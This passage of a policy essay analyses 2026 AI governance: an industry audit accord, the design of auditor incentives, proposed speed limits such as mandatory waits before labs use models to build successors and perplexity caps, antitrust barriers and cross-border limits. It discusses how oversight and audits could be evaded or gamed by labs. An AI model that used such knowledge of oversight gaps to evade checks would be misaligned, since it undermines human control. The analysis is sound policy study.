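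Gan's argument has a gap, though. In the model, safety work takes compute but never makes a lab wait. The accord asks companies to fix the problems that auditors find, and some fixes may mean stopping a training run. An auditor who regularly found such problems would slow a lab down even without a rule about speed. But the accord doesn't require companies to pause training until they fix the problems, so whether a lab slows down depends on the company. Gan also says that the model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

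### Building the means to check a speed limit

The case for the accord is stronger as preparation for a speed limit. Any speed limit needs inspectors, because a lab gains by breaking it in secret. In Gan's contest model, each month of head start raises a lab's odds against each rival by about 8 percent. Rivals that couldn't rule out cheating would have a reason to cheat first. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain.

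Hiring inspectors, training them and giving them access to a company's systems takes time. If they already have that access when Congress or the labs agree on a limit, the limit can take effect much sooner. In the earlier example of a delayed brake on AI, cutting the delay from two years to one reduced the further rise in capability by two thirds. Amodei defends the earlier transparency laws partly because they would help governments react quickly later.

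The accord's auditors may not be the right inspectors for a speed limit. They assess whether safety controls work, but enforcing a speed limit would require them to check how much compute companies use for each kind of research. Anthropic dropped a check of that kind from METR's assessment. Pacing also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them. As WillPetillo and colleagues warn, voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem less necessary.

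If the January standards give auditors access to records of compute and training runs, most of what a speed limit needs will already be in place under the accord. If they cover only paperwork about controls, a later government that wanted a speed limit would have to start almost from the beginning.

### Paying auditors to look hard

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems, which gives the auditor a reason to overlook some. Paying auditors from public funds removes that problem but can create another. *Both Eyes Open*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, studies this second problem using an evolutionary model of a market of private regulators. Amodei also suggests such a market as one way to organise testing.

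Bova and colleagues warn against paying auditors only for catching unsafe behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough audit costs 3 more than a superficial one, and that the government pays a bounty of 10 for each unsafe lab caught, which only thorough audits can do. If half of the labs are unsafe, a thorough auditor earns 5 on average and keeps 2 after the extra cost. But labs learn which auditors are thorough and behave well in front of them. The thorough auditor then catches nobody and loses the extra 3 on each audit, which sets off the same cycle as in Alalawi and colleagues' model of regulators.

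Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. Suppose the fee is 5 and a thorough audit costs 3. A thorough auditor keeps 2 whether or not the client is unsafe. A superficial auditor with an unsafe client keeps the full 5 unless the government discovers the failure, so a thorough auditor earns more on average if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent. With a fee of 10, the chance only has to be above 30 percent.

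The government therefore needs a way to find out what the auditors missed, such as surprise checks by its own experts or reports from staff. The accord's published terms don't include one. Such a system will be hardest to make work for rare catastrophes, because a superficial audit and a thorough one may look equally good for years.

### Limits that labs have proposed

In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law. The first three concern information and overlap with the state laws and the accord. They would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of building its successors, and would pace frontier development more generally.

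One form of speed limit is the compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested before a lab may use a new model to help develop its successors. If a lab finishes a new frontier model every four months, the wait would keep each model out of that research for between half and three quarters of the time until the next one arrives, compared with about 12 percent under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The rule would weaken the loop inside every lab at once, so no lab would fall behind the others by obeying. Labs could still race by using their older models and adding staff and chips.

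Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on November 30, The Next Web reported. Labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The proposal resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as the safety threshold rises, and it requires a measure of ability that rivals accept.

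OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word (or part of a word), one takes the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for models.

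Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Under the race models, the last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a lab that reached the limit could move its compute there and keep racing. This may also be more dangerous, since reinforcement learning was the stage OpenAI halted when it paused in August.

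A limit on research compute would be harder to get around in this way, because it covers every kind of training. But better algorithms let labs achieve more with the same compute, so regulators would have to keep tightening the limit.

*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in The Information, reports that the three companies plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight, possibly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could agree on a standard faster than Congress. But other labs would also have to join, and pledges like those Han and colleagues simulated depend on someone reliably punishing those who break them. It isn't clear who would do that for this body.

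### Competition law and moat-digging

Agreements among rivals to slow down also raise problems under competition law. In an ordinary industry, companies that jointly delayed better products would harm their customers. The race models give a court some reason to be suspicious. Under Gan's common rule, customers get more compute for existing models but wait years longer for better ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves because doing so is worth more to them than racing. A pact that holds back new products and benefits its members looks like a cartel, even if it also prevents a disaster.

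AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term "moat-digging" means using rules to keep competitors out. Its AI task force is unlikely to overlook the issue, since one of its two leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

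Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts review qualifying research ventures and standards work by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm instead of condemning the agreement automatically. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan also cites, warns that the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the law could distinguish agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. However, the model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that an exemption would be harmless.

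Enforcing pledges makes the legal problem worse. Someone has to punish labs that break their pledges, but if several labs jointly refused to deal with a rival that broke one, a court might treat the refusal as an illegal boycott. A law passed by Congress avoids this problem because labs that obey it haven't agreed on anything with each other.

The charge that safety rules protect the leading companies is worth taking seriously. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped shape the accord, which he had started thinking about at a state dinner the week before. The planned standards body belongs to three of the strongest labs. The models don't settle whether such rules serve profit or safety, because in most of them having fewer competitors both raises profits and lowers the risk of disaster.

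An audit with a fixed price of, say, $10 million would hardly matter to Anthropic, but would take half the yearly revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. Amodei's June proposal reduces this problem by covering only models above a compute threshold. A speed limit at the frontier, by contrast, holds back the leaders while others catch up. The charge that rules favour the leaders therefore fits audits and licences better than speed limits, though it would also fit a speed limit that stopped newcomers from ever overtaking the leaders.

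### Rules that stop at the border

A limit on American labs alone can last only as long as their lead over China, which is why Gan's 12-month version of the common rule achieves much less than the full one. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wants the United States to keep its chip export controls, which protect the lead, while seeking a safety agreement with China.

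The two aims may conflict, since China could see the controls as an attempt to win the race rather than to buy time for safety. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it wouldn't let either country check how fast the other is moving. Britain's compact could add independent checks if China accepted them, although general principles about human control would be much easier to sign.

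### How well the models did

The government's first response was faster than expected from models in which rules arrive years after the harm. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and California sued after less than four months, though no federal legislation had followed by early December. The capacity-limiter model would describe this response as a quick but weak brake, which never catches up with capability. The events also fit WillPetillo and colleagues' idea that pressure is lost at each step, since most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, but the resulting agreement was voluntary and didn't mention speed.

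The models were worse at predicting what each party wanted. The state transparency laws came before the July break-in and had support from a company they would bind, while WillPetillo and colleagues mostly expect the industry to lobby against restrictions. Game theory explains that support better, since labs in a race can gain from a rule that binds them all. But most race models treat the government as a referee. They leave out a president whose statements changed direction several times in ten weeks, companies that help write their own rules, and a federal government that wants its labs to beat China's. They also assume that labs are free to make agreements with each other, which ignores competition law.

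It is too early to judge Gan's prediction that the accord won't slow the race. Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run in November, so slower progress in early 2027 wouldn't show that audits slow labs down. A fairer test would compare the share of compute that Google, Meta and xAI use for capability research before and after their auditors start work. If that share falls at labs that haven't announced a pause, the audits are having more effect than the model predicts.
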